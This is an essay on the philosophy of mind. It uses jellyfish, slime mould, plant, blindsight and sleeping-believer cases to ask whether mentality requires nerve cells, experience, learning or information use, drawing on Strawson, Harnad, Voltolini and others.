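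The jellyfish judges how far away a root is by how dark it looks against the water. In clear water only distant roots look faint, but in murky water near ones do as well. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested whether the animals could learn that a faint object was close. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that the researchers put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey and white stripes on its wall and filmed them for about seven minutes. At first the animals bumped into the wall an average of 1.8 times a minute. By the last couple of minutes the rate had fallen to 0.78, and their average distance from the wall had grown from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres.

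The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he wanted the result to be true but would need to see more animals, because there were few in the study and their performance varied a lot. Fewer bumps alone would not show learning, since a jellyfish that swam more slowly would also bump into things less often.

The team's second experiment is more persuasive. They cut off rhopalia and showed them pale grey bars on a screen, which the rhopalia at first ignored. The researchers then paired the bars with a weak electric pulse in place of the bump. After training, the rhopalia responded to the bars with the signals they normally send when a jellyfish dodges an obstacle. Five training sessions were enough, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, and the response did not increase when the researchers gave the bars and pulses separately.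 This comparison, which resembles the one between master and yoked rats, shows that the pulses did not simply make the tissue more excitable. Slower swimming cannot explain the result either, because the rhopalia were detached from the jellyfish.

Few people had expected a jellyfish to learn this way. In 2021 *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reported that nearly all attempts to show associative learning in cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones, had failed, and that the one positive report had not held up. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published Bielecki's study, classes what the jellyfish did as operant conditioning, which means learning to do something to get a desired outcome.

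Bielecki suggests that learning may be "an integral part of nerve cells", or of very small circuits of them. *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), an announcement from Garm's institution, the University of Copenhagen, calls the ability to change behaviour through experience one of the most advanced attributes of a nervous system. If all organisms with nerve cells could learn, and no others could, the anatomical line would mark a real difference in what organisms can do. The jellyfish supports the first part of this claim, because it suggests that very few nerve cells are enough for learning. Testing the second part requires an organism that has none.

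### A single cell on a quinine bridge

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives in damp forest litter. In the stage that researchers study, it is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can cover 900 square centimetres. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) explains that every patch of the cell contracts rhythmically and pushes fluid through a network of tubes. Food speeds up the contractions nearby, and fluid then flows towards it. Neighbouring patches synchronise one another's contractions, so an event at one edge can affect the other.

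Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested whether this cell habituates. They connected each slime mould to a patch of food with a 13-millimetre bridge of agar gel, and gave it a new bridge and new food every day for five days. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid.

| Bridge | Slime moulds | Wait before entering, day 1 | Time to cross, day 1 | What remained on day 6 |
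|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agar | 200 | About 1 hour | About 1 hour | – |
| Quinine | 140 | 2.5 hours | 4 hours | Crossed somewhat more slowly than on plain agar |
| Caffeine | 70 | Almost 5 hours | As fast as on plain agar | Entered later than on plain agar |

On the first day, the slime moulds crossed the quinine and caffeine in thin strands, whereas they spread out widely on plain agar. Over the next four days, they entered sooner and in broader strands, and the quinine group doubled its crossing speed.

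On the sixth day, the researchers gave some of the trained slime moulds the repellent they were used to and others the one they had never encountered. Those given the familiar repellent spread out almost as they would on plain agar, while those given the unfamiliar one held back as much as slime moulds that had encountered neither. If training had tired the cells or dulled their chemical senses in general, they would have held back less from both.

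The swap worked in both directions, so it is better evidence than shaking the Mimosa plants that had stopped responding to drops. The plants may have responded to the shake only because it was a stronger stimulus than a drop. A difference in strength cannot explain both results of the swap, because quinine would have to be both stronger and weaker than caffeine.

Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, notes that neuroscientists use this kind of specificity to tell habituation from sensory adaptation and tired muscles. But the slime mould would also have ignored quinine and balked at caffeine if only its quinine receptors had become less sensitive. Boisseau and colleagues think the change probably happens at the sensors and not anywhere more central. Even then, the change would have to last from one day's bridge to the next. It wore off after the cells had two days of plain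 bridges, completely for quinine and partly for caffeine.

Researchers have since investigated how slime moulds store the memory. Earlier experiments had suggested that the cell absorbs and keeps some of the repellent. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* confirmed the quinine result after four days of training. It also found that the cell's tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training, and that disrupting them afterwards affected the habituated behaviour, which should not happen if the stored chemical were the whole memory. Audrey Dussutour's team has also transferred the habit between slime moulds. According to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, they cut slime moulds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of them to tolerate salt, and let the pieces fuse in various combinations. A fused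 slime mould ignored salt if even one of its parts had been trained.

The mechanism is still unknown, but it may be very simple. In Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, the speed of the cell's advancing tip is

speed = γ(*p*<sub>r</sub> − *p*<sub>f</sub>),

where *p*<sub>r</sub> is the pressure of the fluid at the rear, which pushes the tip forward, *p*<sub>f</sub> is the pressure at the front, which pushes it back, and γ is a constant. Quinine alters the chemistry that sets the front pressure, and the effect seeps slowly to the rear. Nothing except these two pressures carries over from one day to the next. Yet the model reproduces the faster crossings, the recovery after two days, and the fact that earlier quinine makes no difference to crossing a plain bridge. Its weakness is that it treats a repellent as either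 present or absent, so it can't explain why a cell that is used to quinine balks at caffeine.

Gershman instead describes habituation as an inference. The organism estimates from noisy signals whether something dangerous is there, becomes more certain with each harmless repetition, and responds less. This accounts for most of the standard features of habituation in any organism. The two models are compatible, since the first describes how a cell might habituate and Gershman's describes why habituating makes sense. Saying that the slime mould has "concluded" that quinine is harmless applies the language of inference to something that two pressures might explain, without adding to what we know about the cell.

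### What the comparison leaves open

If habituation counts as learning, the slime mould shows that an organism can learn without nerve cells. Nerve cells may still make a difference, because the jellyfish linked two events, a faint bar and a bump, while the slime mould only stopped reacting to one. Perhaps association requires nerve cells or something equally elaborate. Nishi and colleagues cite evidence that *Physarum* can anticipate regular changes in its surroundings, which looks like more than habituation, but keeping time is not the same as linking one event with another.

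A jellyfish and a slime mould differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate what nerve cells contribute. It would be better to train the same animal with and without nerve cells. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* considers this experiment for *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish. Normal *Hydra* habituate. In 1905 Wagner found that they stop contracting after repeated jolts, and some fifty years later Rushforth and colleagues ruled out fatigue by showing that the animals still contracted in response to light. If *Hydra* without nerve cells could not habituate, that would show that this animal needs nerve cells to do so, but not that every organism does.

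If only organisms with nerve cells learned by association, having nerve cells would be a convenient sign of an important ability, and the anatomical line would matter because of that ability. Anyone who had chosen the line for that reason ought to move it if someone later reproduced the finding that pea plants learn by association.

### Guts and blood pressure

For many people the rule is too broad. The wall of the gut has a network of nerve cells that can move food along without signals from the brain. When someone stands up, stretch sensors in the large arteries register the fall in blood pressure and signal to the medulla, which makes the heart beat faster and the blood vessels narrow. A nervous system does both, so by the rule both are mental, but hardly anyone would call them that. Romanes used the heartbeat as an example of a useful movement that involves neither choice nor consciousness.

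A defender of the definition can accept this result, since a definition need not match ordinary usage in every case. But if digestion counts as mental, learning that a creature has mental processes does little to show whether it is conscious.

Restricting the rule to brains doesn't help much. It excludes the gut and everything the jellyfish does, but still counts the control of blood pressure as mental, because the medulla is part of the brain. Counting only nervous activity that involves learning or feeling gives a more natural list, but then learning or feeling determines most of what is on it. A defender of the rule also has to explain why learning is mental in a severed rhopalium but not in a slime mould, and answering that the slime mould has no nerve cells only repeats the rule.

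That exclusion makes the rule too narrow for anyone who defines the mental by learning. Someone who defines it by awareness would object that if a slime mould did feel something on the quinine bridge, the rule would class the feeling as non-mental. Few people on any side of these disputes would want to say that.

### What counts as a nervous system

The rule is also less precise than it looks, because "nervous system" needs a definition too. We can define it by its parts, as a system of neurons, which are cells that typically have long fibres and pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. We can also define it by what it does. In Huxley's account of the crayfish, the nervous system is fundamentally an apparatus that connects two separate parts of the body so that a change in one leads to a change in the other. He compared a nerve to a wooden rod twenty feet long. If someone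 holds a tuning fork to one end, a sounding board at the other end hums, although nobody can see anything happen in the wood.

In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo credit plants with a "phyto-nervous" system. They agree that plants have no neurons or synapses, but they regard the cells that produce and pass on electrical pulses as functionally equivalent to neurons. The pulses travel along the bundles of vessels that also carry water and nutrients. In the trunk of a papaya tree, cross-links join these bundles into a network, which the physicist J. C. Bose described in 1926 as a system of nerves that lets the plant act as a single whole. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo suggest that plants might learn by altering the connections in such a network, much as animals do by altering synapses.

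They offer this as a working hypothesis, and it needs more evidence than they give. A network can carry signals without changing with experience. Mimosa's habituation is some evidence that plants learn, but it doesn't show that they do so by rewiring their vessels. Even Monica Gagliano, who thinks plants have cognition, dislikes the vocabulary. In a comment that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo print in a footnote, she objects that it forces plants into an animal model and deprives them of "their own unique way of doing their thing".

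Defining a nervous system by function also makes it hard to exclude other things. The slime mould fits Huxley's description, because food at one edge changes the contractions at the other. So does a gland that releases a hormone into the blood. Requiring electrical pulses would exclude the gland and keep the plant, but we would then have to explain why electricity matters more than fluid or hormones. The obvious answers are that it is fast, or that it can carry signals to one place and not another. Both are matters of degree, and an anatomist can't check either by looking for a type of cell.

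The definition based on cells is easy to apply but does not explain why those cells should matter. The definition based on function begins to explain this, but it lacks the clear line that made the rule attractive.

### Adams and the garage door

Fred Adams excluded plants on different grounds. In the 2018 article to which Segundo-Ortin and Calvo were replying, he compared a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects something in the way. Information controls what happens in both cases, but he held that the plant, like the door, "thinks not, cognizes not". He argued that plants and bacteria respond inflexibly to the here and now, and that what botanists call learning is really genetic change over generations. He accepted words like "decide" as metaphors, but thought that real cognition requires concepts and beliefs, which can be true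 or false.

Much of the reply consists of experiments on how flexibly plants grow. Creeping cinquefoil grew upwards when researchers simulated dense neighbours of its own height, grew larger leaves when the simulated neighbours were tall and dense, and sent out longer runners when they were tall and scattered. In another experiment, thale cress roots growing down towards a salty layer bent upwards before they reached it.

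These plants are more versatile than a garage door, but a plant that combines several present cues is still responding to the "here and now," in Adams's phrase. The salt researchers explained that roots can sense a gradient of ions, but a root that turns away from a gradient is responding to salt that has already reached it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that simple rules, such as letting salt override gravity, might explain some of these results.

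They also cite pea-root experiments, reported by Novoplansky in 2016, that are a bigger problem for Adams. Young plants put more growth into roots where nutrients were increasing than into roots where they were steady, even when the steady supply was richer. An increase is a relation between the present level and an earlier one, so something in the plant must register or retain the difference. The reply also relies on Gagliano's maze experiment, whose result later failed to replicate. The slime mould is now better evidence than the maze. Its response to quinine on the sixth day depended on the previous five days, and its recovery within two days rules out a genetic change over generations. An organism evidently doesn't need neurons to be affected by more than the here and now.

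This refutes Adams's factual claim as a general rule about organisms without nerves, but not his requirement that cognition involve concepts. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that some theories of cognition do not use representations, and that Adams assumes these theories are false. They recommend asking first whether plants anticipate events and only then what mechanism explains it. That is good advice for studying anticipation, but Adams could grant that mallow leaves turn before dawn to where the sun will rise and still decline to call it cognition until he knows how they do it.

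Their other objection is more damaging. If cognition requires concepts, it is doubtful whether many animals have any, and researchers who study animal cognition would have to give up much of their subject. The box jellyfish would almost certainly fail Adams's requirement despite its thousands of neurons, so the requirement does not support a line between organisms with nerve cells and those without.

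### Is all life cognitive?

Others, at the opposite extreme, think that cognition is common to all life. The biologist Pamela Lyon and her colleagues have developed this idea into the framework of "basal cognition". As Reid presents it, complex cognition must have evolved from simpler systems, so researchers should work up from the simplest organisms that show the relevant abilities instead of down from human beings. Reid adds that every organism lives in a complex and dangerous world and would benefit from detecting, storing and learning from information. On this view, it is strange to keep the word "cognition" for the few organisms that evolved neurons.

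This has worked well as advice about research, since it led people to test slime moulds, but it is weaker as an argument about what cognition is. Wings evolved from limbs that were not wings, and cognition could likewise have evolved from something simpler that was not cognition. The usefulness of an ability also doesn't show that an organism has it, since a tree in a drought would benefit from walking to a river but cannot walk.

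How capable the slime mould seems also depends on how generously one describes it. *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid ground that already has slime on it. Reid describes a test in which the cell has to get round a U-shaped barrier to reach sugar. When researchers coat the whole surface with slime beforehand, the cell's own trail no longer stands out, and it loses what Reid calls an externalised memory. The trail serves one function of a memory, since it keeps the cell from searching the same place twice. But the simple rule "avoid slime" would produce the same behaviour, and a person who follows footprints out of a wood isn't remembering the way. Whether or not one counts the trail as memory, one would predict the same path round the barrier.

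## Abilities without experience: sorting machines, blindsight and sleeping believers

Some people refuse to call the slime mould's trail a memory because they think that a slime mould feels nothing, and that nothing mental goes on in a thing without experience. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), tests this idea on abilities that people share with machines, such as playing chess, doing sums and telling shapes apart. We readily call these abilities mental in a person but hesitate to do so in a machine, and Strawson thinks the main reason is that we suppose the machine experiences nothing. He assumes that we are right about the machines he discusses, but he doesn't claim that no machine could ever have experience.

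### Five ways to sort circles from squares

Strawson's main example is the ability to separate round shapes from square ones. Very different things can do it:

- A box with a round hole and a square hole. The round hole is slightly wider than the square one, so the discs are too wide for the square hole and the corners of the squares catch on the rim of the round one.
- A clockwork machine that moves the shapes into position once someone has put them in a tray.
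- A machine that relies on electronic signals from a sensor arm or a light detector.
- A living creature with "natural blindsight", which sorts the shapes by the light they reflect but has no experience of any kind.
- A human being, who looks at the shapes and sees which is which.

Blindsight is a real condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain on which normal sight depends. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), describes the most studied patient, GY, who lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at the age of eight. GY said he had lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When researchers flash a light in most parts of that region, he says he sees nothing. But when they make him choose between two answers, such as two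 directions of movement, he does much better than chance and sometimes gets nearly every answer right. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O in the half of his visual field where he reported seeing nothing.

Most researchers have concluded that blindsight patients can tell apart things they are not aware of at all, though Phillips disagrees. Strawson's argument requires only that it be possible for a creature to sort things using visual information without having any visual experience.

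### What each response costs

Strawson sets out five responses to the abilities that we seem to share with machines.

| Response | In a person | In a machine without experience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is mental wherever it occurs | Mental | Mental | Something that experiences nothing has mental properties |
| The ability is mental wherever it occurs, and whatever has it is a mental being | Mental | Mental, so the machine is a mental being | Even the box with two holes may qualify |
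| The ability is not mental anywhere | Not mental | Not mental | Playing chess and doing sums are not mental even in people |
| The ability is mental only in beings that have experience | Mental | Not mental | The same ability is mental in one owner and not in another |
| People and machines do not really share the ability | Mental | The machine lacks it | A machine that wins at chess has not really played |

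People who agree that having one mental property makes something a mental being can still reach opposite conclusions about the machine. Those who take its ability to be mental conclude that the machine is a mental being, while those who find it obvious that the machine is not a mental being conclude that the ability is not mental.

We can avoid both conclusions by saying that whether an ability is mental depends on who or what has it. Strawson admits that this "cheerfully violates" Leibniz's Law, the principle that if two things are one and the same, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The violation may be only apparent. The same act of signing a contract can bind an adult but not a child, and "mental" could likewise describe a particular creature's having an ability, rather than the ability by itself. But anyone who defends this view has to explain why experience matters to sorting,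 as lawyers can explain why age matters to a contract.

Denying that the machine really has the ability is consistent with Leibniz's Law. Strawson supports this option with two machines that ask and answer personal questions, one "kindly" and the other "heartlessly". Neither is really kind or heartless, because there is nobody there to have the attitudes. He suggests that the same may be true, less obviously, of playing chess. The comparison gets weaker as the abilities get simpler. Kindness involves caring about someone, so a machine without attitudes lacks part of what the word means, but the rules of chess do not depend on what the players feel. Denying that the box sorts the shapes is harder still, since the shapes end up in the right places.

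### How must experience be connected to sorting?

If sorting is mental only in beings with experience, it still matters how the experience is related to the sorting. Strawson imagines a creature that can hear but sorts shapes with a mechanism just like the box with two holes. Its hearing has nothing to do with its sorting, so having experiences does not seem to make the ability mental. Putting the mechanism inside the creature's brain may not make the ability mental either, because the mechanism might work like the nervous control of the heartbeat, which people do not usually call mental.

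An obvious remedy is to require that the sorting depend on the capacity for a relevant kind of experience. Strawson tests this on a person who loses normal sight but keeps excellent blindsight and can still sort the shapes. Some people will say that the ability is still mental, though it no longer depends on experience. Others will say that it never depended on experience. Others again will say that it used to be mental but no longer is. Strawson concludes that there is no single right answer, and that this isn't because we lack information.

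He is right about part of this disagreement. Whether the person's sorting depended on visual experience before the injury is a question about how the brain works, and experiments might help answer it. But people who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether to call the remaining ability mental.

### Strawson's definition of a mental being

Strawson nevertheless proposes a firm definition, on which something is a mental being if and only if it is an experiencing being. To include people who are unconscious or in dreamless sleep, he counts anything that currently has all the equipment it needs for experience. He thinks this line is sharp, even though nobody knows exactly where it runs.

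Strawson adds that only mental beings can have mental properties. On his account, we first ask whether a creature has experience. He starts there, rather than listing the mental properties and calling anything that has one a mental being, because he thinks the word "mental" is too unsettled for that approach. If a creature has experience, its experiences are mental, but which of its other properties are mental may be "no more than a matter of convenient theoretical or terminological decision". He says that he is expounding an intuition and not arguing for it.

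Those who reject the intuition see a continuum of nervous control running from sea slugs to human thought. It includes the desert ant, which can walk straight home in the dark after zigzagging away from its nest. They think mental life began before experience did, though the arrival of experience was important. Someone who reserves the word "mental" for experience will date the beginning of mental life later, but need not disagree about what happened in evolution.

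Strawson's definition has the odd consequence that two spinal cords could do exactly the same thing, but only one cord's activity could be called mental. Grau's rats could not feel shocks to their hind legs through their brains, but their brains still worked and they presumably felt other things, which made them mental beings. The definition therefore allows us to call the learning in their severed cords mental, even if the cords felt nothing. If a frog without a brain feels nothing, however, then nothing its cord does is mental.

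Strawson sees the same difficulty in vision. A great deal of unfelt brain processing leads up to seeing something. If we call this processing mental in ourselves, under his definition we still can't call it mental in a naturally blindsighted creature without experience, however similar it is. He says this combination feels "rather unstable". We could call the processing mental in both cases, but then a being without experience would have mental processes. If we called it mental in neither, much of what vision scientists study would not be mental. Strawson likes calling it mental in both cases least, and expects a balanced view to "seesaw" between calling it mental only in us and calling it mental in neither.

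### Louis's beliefs and his blood sugar

To ask what else counts as mental in a being that does have experience, Strawson uses an ordinary man called Louis. While Louis is in a dreamless sleep, he still believes that water is wet, intends to go to Paris next week and prefers black olives to green. When he is awake and works out whether 17 × 19 = 323, processes that he does not experience help him to get the answer. Asleep or awake, his brain also has to maintain its supply of blood sugar. Four positions give different verdicts:

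| What counts as mental | A conscious thought | A belief during dreamless sleep | Unfelt processing behind sight or arithmetic | Blood-sugar upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Experience and beliefs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Experience, beliefs and unfelt processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experience and unfelt processing, but not beliefs | Yes | No | Yes | No |

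The last position, though it may look strange, would suit someone who doubts that "belief" names anything real in the brain but has no such doubts about visual processing. Strawson thinks ordinary speech favours counting beliefs as mental, and probably unfelt processing too.

Anyone who counts unfelt processing as mental needs a reason to exclude the regulation of blood sugar, which nobody in this discussion wants to call mental. It also takes place in the brain, is unfelt, and is necessary for sight. Strawson points out that everything the brain does involves molecules, so its mental and chemical events are not two separate sets. We can describe the same activity in chemical terms or as a calculation, and he suggests that unfelt activity may deserve to be called mental when we describe it as a calculation. This doesn't seem enough to exclude blood sugar regulation, because we can also describe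 that as a calculation, in which the body compares the present level with a target and corrects the difference.

Piredda and Di Francesco (2020), in *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, offer a better reason. They treat conscious states as the typical mental states, and count an unfelt process as mental if it delivers its results directly to consciousness or is closely integrated with processes that do. This includes the early stages of vision but excludes low-level chemistry. They take the structure of the proposal from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, who accept that in some grey areas there is no deep fact about whether a state is mental. A grey area can arise with blood sugar, for example, because a sudden fall can make a person feel faint. Piredda and Di Francesco could reply that feeling faint is an effect of the fall and not the result of a process that was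 working something out, but they would then have to explain that difference.

### Does the sleeping man have anything mental in him?

Even while Louis sleeps, it is true that he believes water is wet. This seems to show that something mental exists in him at the time. Strawson tries to resist that conclusion on behalf of the view that only experience is mental. He compares Louis to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet in a silent room. The disc is a recording of the quartet, but there is no music in the room. Similarly, it is true that Louis has the belief, because his brain is in a condition that would produce certain thoughts and actions if he were awake. On this view, nothing in the sleeping brain is about water.

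Strawson extends the comparison by imagining the sleeping brain connected to a machine, so that the brain's activity produces a light show instead of thoughts. He takes this to show that the activity is in itself no more about water than about lights.

But the machine would work just as well with a waking brain, and Strawson does not conclude that waking thoughts are about nothing. He thinks experience self-evidently has its own content, whatever we connect it to. The light show therefore illustrates his view but gives no independent support for it. Someone who thinks Louis's belief is about water because of his past dealings with water can accept everything in the story. Strawson says only that, on the view he is defending, such a history is not enough.

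Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, holds nearly the opposite view, that *all* belief is unconscious, because a belief can last through a night's sleep while conscious thinking is an event. He also doubts that people have a collection of separate beliefs, since there seems to be no sensible answer to how many beliefs someone has. He proposes that each person has a single unconscious "worldview", and that we describe parts of it when we say what the person believes. Three people on Westminster Bridge can all believe that the building in front of them is the British Parliament, even if one of them confuses "British" with "English" and another confuses parliament with government.

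Crane calls the worldview psychological because its purpose is to represent the world as it is. He adds that psychologists and cognitive scientists appeal to unconscious mental structures without difficulty. This is good evidence that such structures help explain what people do, but weaker evidence that we should call them mental, because Strawson also accepts that something in Louis lasts through the night and explains what he does in the morning, and doesn't call it mental.

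Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, sides with the stricter view and denies that the dispute is merely verbal. She starts from an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to remember, such as that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it contains some of his beliefs and is part of his mind. Gertler accepts the comparison but concludes instead that stored beliefs are not strictly part of the mind, even when they are in the brain. The published version, *Overextending the mind?* (Gertler, 2007), limits the mind to experiences and "occurrent" attitudes, those actually taking place in thought.

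She argues in part that the notebook affects Otto's walk only by making him consciously believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. If he misread the entry, he would act on his misreading. She also imagines that Otto shares the notebook with his twin, Ingo. If the notebook contained beliefs, the brothers would share a single mental state, not just an opinion, and neither would have special access to it.

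Clark and Chalmers objected that a self made up only of passing states would lack continuity. Gertler replies that a lasting brain could connect a person's passing thoughts, just as cars belong together because they come from one factory, although the factory is not itself a car.

She thinks the question is about more than a word, because the boundary of the mind is also the boundary of the self. By "self" she means what explains behaviour, distinguishes one person from another, and consists of states to which the person has special access. These requirements may pick out different states, in which case we would still have to decide which requirement matters most. For example, if two people are both thinking that it is raining, their stored memories would do more to distinguish them than their present thoughts do.

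### Harnad: "mental" means "felt"

In *Weasel Words for “Consciousness”* (2023), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that only felt states are mental. On his account, a fact stored in someone's head is no more mental than a fact stored in a book. The fact in the head becomes mental when the person thinks it, because thinking it feels like something. "An unfelt thought is not a thought at all," he writes. He counts deep sleep as an unfelt state, along with the brain's search for a name on the tip of the tongue, until the person remembers it.

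Harnad calls "mental", "conscious" and "subjective" weasel words because he thinks they all mean "felt" while seeming to mean something more. He tests a sentence that uses them by substituting "felt" and checking whether the sentence is still informative. In *Doing, Feeling and Weaselling*, a correspondent agrees with his view of "mental states as conscious or felt states", and Harnad's substitution turns the phrase into "felt states as felt or felt states".

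The result sounds silly only because the test assumes that the words are synonyms. When the same correspondent asked whether mental states might be cognitive states such as memory in cells, Harnad replaced "mental" with "internal" instead of "felt". That was a sensible reading of the question, and it suggests that people sometimes use "mental" for more than feeling. He is therefore recommending a use of the word more than describing its current use.

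Harnad also thinks that the distinction between cognitive activities and "vegetative" ones, such as digestion, would be meaningless if nothing were felt. On his view, whether plants have cognition is a question of fact, because it depends on whether they feel. But the experiments on peas and Mimosa were not designed to test whether plants feel, and people who use "cognition" to mean learning or anticipation were asking a different question.

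In *Diverging on Terms, Converging on Substance*, Harnad agreed with Strawson that they differed only in terminology if "feeling" meant the qualitative character of experience. They still disagree about the word "mental". Harnad thinks it has one clear meaning that other words have obscured, whereas Strawson thinks it "pulls in several directions" and that this does no harm, because we can say everything we want without it.

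Harnad had pointed out that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction in terms. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2012) replied that he was asking whether mental states in general, including thoughts, desires and perceptions, could occur without being conscious. The contradiction does not settle that question. An unfelt desire is a contradiction only if being felt is part of what "desire" means, and Rosenthal wanted Harnad to argue that it is.

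### Unconscious causes of behaviour

Voltolini (2023), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, defends a similar boundary without claiming that the words are synonyms. He holds that a state is mental if and only if it is an experience. On this view, conscious thoughts must have a felt character of their own, as sensations do. He accepts that people have unconscious beliefs, desires and perceptions, and that these are about things, but he denies that they are mental.

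The main objection is that these states help to explain what people do. Voltolini discusses a case of neglect, a condition in which brain damage leaves a person unaware of things on one side. Researchers showed a patient two pictures of a house, one with flames on the left. The patient said the houses looked the same, but preferred to live in the one that was not burning. Healthy people can also respond accurately to things they consciously misperceive. In one visual illusion, the circles around two equal discs make them appear to differ in size, but people who reach for the discs open their fingers to fit the true size.

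Voltolini replies that something can explain behaviour without being mental. He imagines a man whose digestion stops because of a shock. Through his nervous system, this leads to a terrifying hallucination, and he runs away. The digestive trouble helps to explain why he ran, but nobody calls it mental. Reasons need not be mental either. A student might give up on a mathematics book partly because a theorem is so complicated, but the theorem is not a state of anyone's mind.

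These examples refute the claim that whatever explains behaviour must be mental, but the objection can be more specific. Unconscious beliefs seem mental because they are inside a person and guide behaviour through their content. An unconscious belief that something is dangerous, for example, makes a person run because of what it is about. Neither of Voltolini's examples has both features, since the digestive trouble is not about anything and the theorem, though it has content, is not a state inside the student. Voltolini can still refuse to call states with both features mental, but his examples do not show that we should refuse too.

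He also rejects Gertler's comparison with a car factory. He thinks an unconscious desire can keep influencing a series of conscious states after starting it, as Freudians say of Oedipus's desire for his mother. If the desire only started the series, we could leave it out once we knew what those states were. The Oedipus example comes from a play and a disputed theory, but a person who keeps making the same choice without knowing why would raise the same difficulty.

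Strawson gives more ordinary examples of unfelt thinking. In one, someone is stuck on a problem because several claims that seem certain contradict one another. She goes on holiday and gives the problem no thought. When she returns, she sees that one of the claims is true only on a condition that may not hold. We naturally suppose that some process in her brain was working on those very claims. A defender of the strict view can answer that the process had no more mental content than the workings of a pocket calculator. Strawson does not see how anyone could argue such a person out of this position, though he doesn't claim to have proved the position.

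### Is blindsight really unconscious?

The objection from perception also depends on whether people perceive things without any awareness of them. Phillips argues that blindsight is faint and abnormal conscious vision, which patients are too cautious to report. He relies on signal detection theory, in which the evidence that a person has for a stimulus varies from moment to moment, even when nothing is there. The person's sensitivity is

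*d*′ = (average evidence with a stimulus − average evidence without one) / standard deviation.

A person says "I see it" only when the evidence passes a threshold, which may be low or high. Suppose that the evidence is normally distributed, that a stimulus raises its average by two standard deviations (*d*′ = 2), and that the threshold is four standard deviations above the average without a stimulus. The person will report only about 2% of the stimuli. But if an experimenter asks which of two moments contained the stimulus, the person can choose the one with more evidence, and will be right about 92% of the time. Someone who guesses well but consistently denies seeing anything could therefore still be weakly aware of the stimuli.

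Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply by citing an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the same man gave both sets of reports in the same experiment, and he was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side. His bets there were less closely related to whether he was right, which suggests that he knew he was doing well overall but could not tell which answers were right.

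Phillips can say that GY used a different threshold on each side because the experiences were so different. Michel and Lau doubt this, since people with normal sight are not very good at using different thresholds for different places. They accept that some patients are aware of something in the blind area. But a vague sense that something has happened cannot explain how a patient tells an X from an O. Phillips's view requires patients to be conscious of the features they discriminate, and he has less evidence for this than he has that they are aware of something.

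Better questionnaires have not settled whether blindsight patients lack awareness of what they detect. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose answers such as "weak experience" instead of just "seen" or "not seen", but it does not deny that blindsight is possible. Michel and Lau had already found a problem with one study that Phillips cited in support of such scales. The patient reported awareness more than half the time but performed no better than chance in four of the five tasks, so the reports were a poor guide to what the patient could discriminate. The answer also depends on what researchers mean by awareness. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) uses the term broadly enough to include a nonvisual sense of "something".

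Researchers who study people with normal sight have the same disagreement. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *New methods, old questions*, that some researchers take any better-than-chance discrimination as evidence of awareness, while others take the same performance as evidence of unconscious perception if the person denies seeing anything. Newer experiments have had mixed results. One team asked people which of two judgements they were more confident about and found no sign of perception without awareness. Another team briefly showed people images before a task. Images that people rated as invisible affected only their fastest responses, whereas visible ones affected slow responses too. This suggests that the invisible images had a different kind of effect, but Jimenez and colleagues note that these images may simply have produced a weaker signal.

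Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. This assumption does not explain why GY reported awareness so much less often on one side.

If Phillips is right, blindsight is no objection to Voltolini's definition, because the patients experience what they discriminate. If Michel and Lau are right, Voltolini has to say that GY's perception of things he denied being aware of was not mental, even though GY could discriminate between them and bet money on his answers. The sleeping Louis is a problem for Voltolini either way, because Louis still believes that water is wet, and nobody suggests that he is even faintly aware of this all night.

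## Is the boundary discovered or chosen?

Voltolini and his critics agree that, while asleep, Louis still believes that water is wet, but they disagree about whether this belief is mental. Many of the earlier cases lead to similar disagreements. The table applies five definitions of "mental" to eight of those cases, judging only the performance or state described, not the creature's other abilities. "Unknown" means that the verdict depends on a fact nobody has established, and "wording" means that it depends on how someone spells out the definition.

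| Case | Experience | Nervous activity | Learning | Purposive behaviour | Use of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brainless frog wipes off acid with its other foot | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rat's severed spinal cord learns to keep a leg up | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pea seedling grows towards a fan that came with light | Unknown | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
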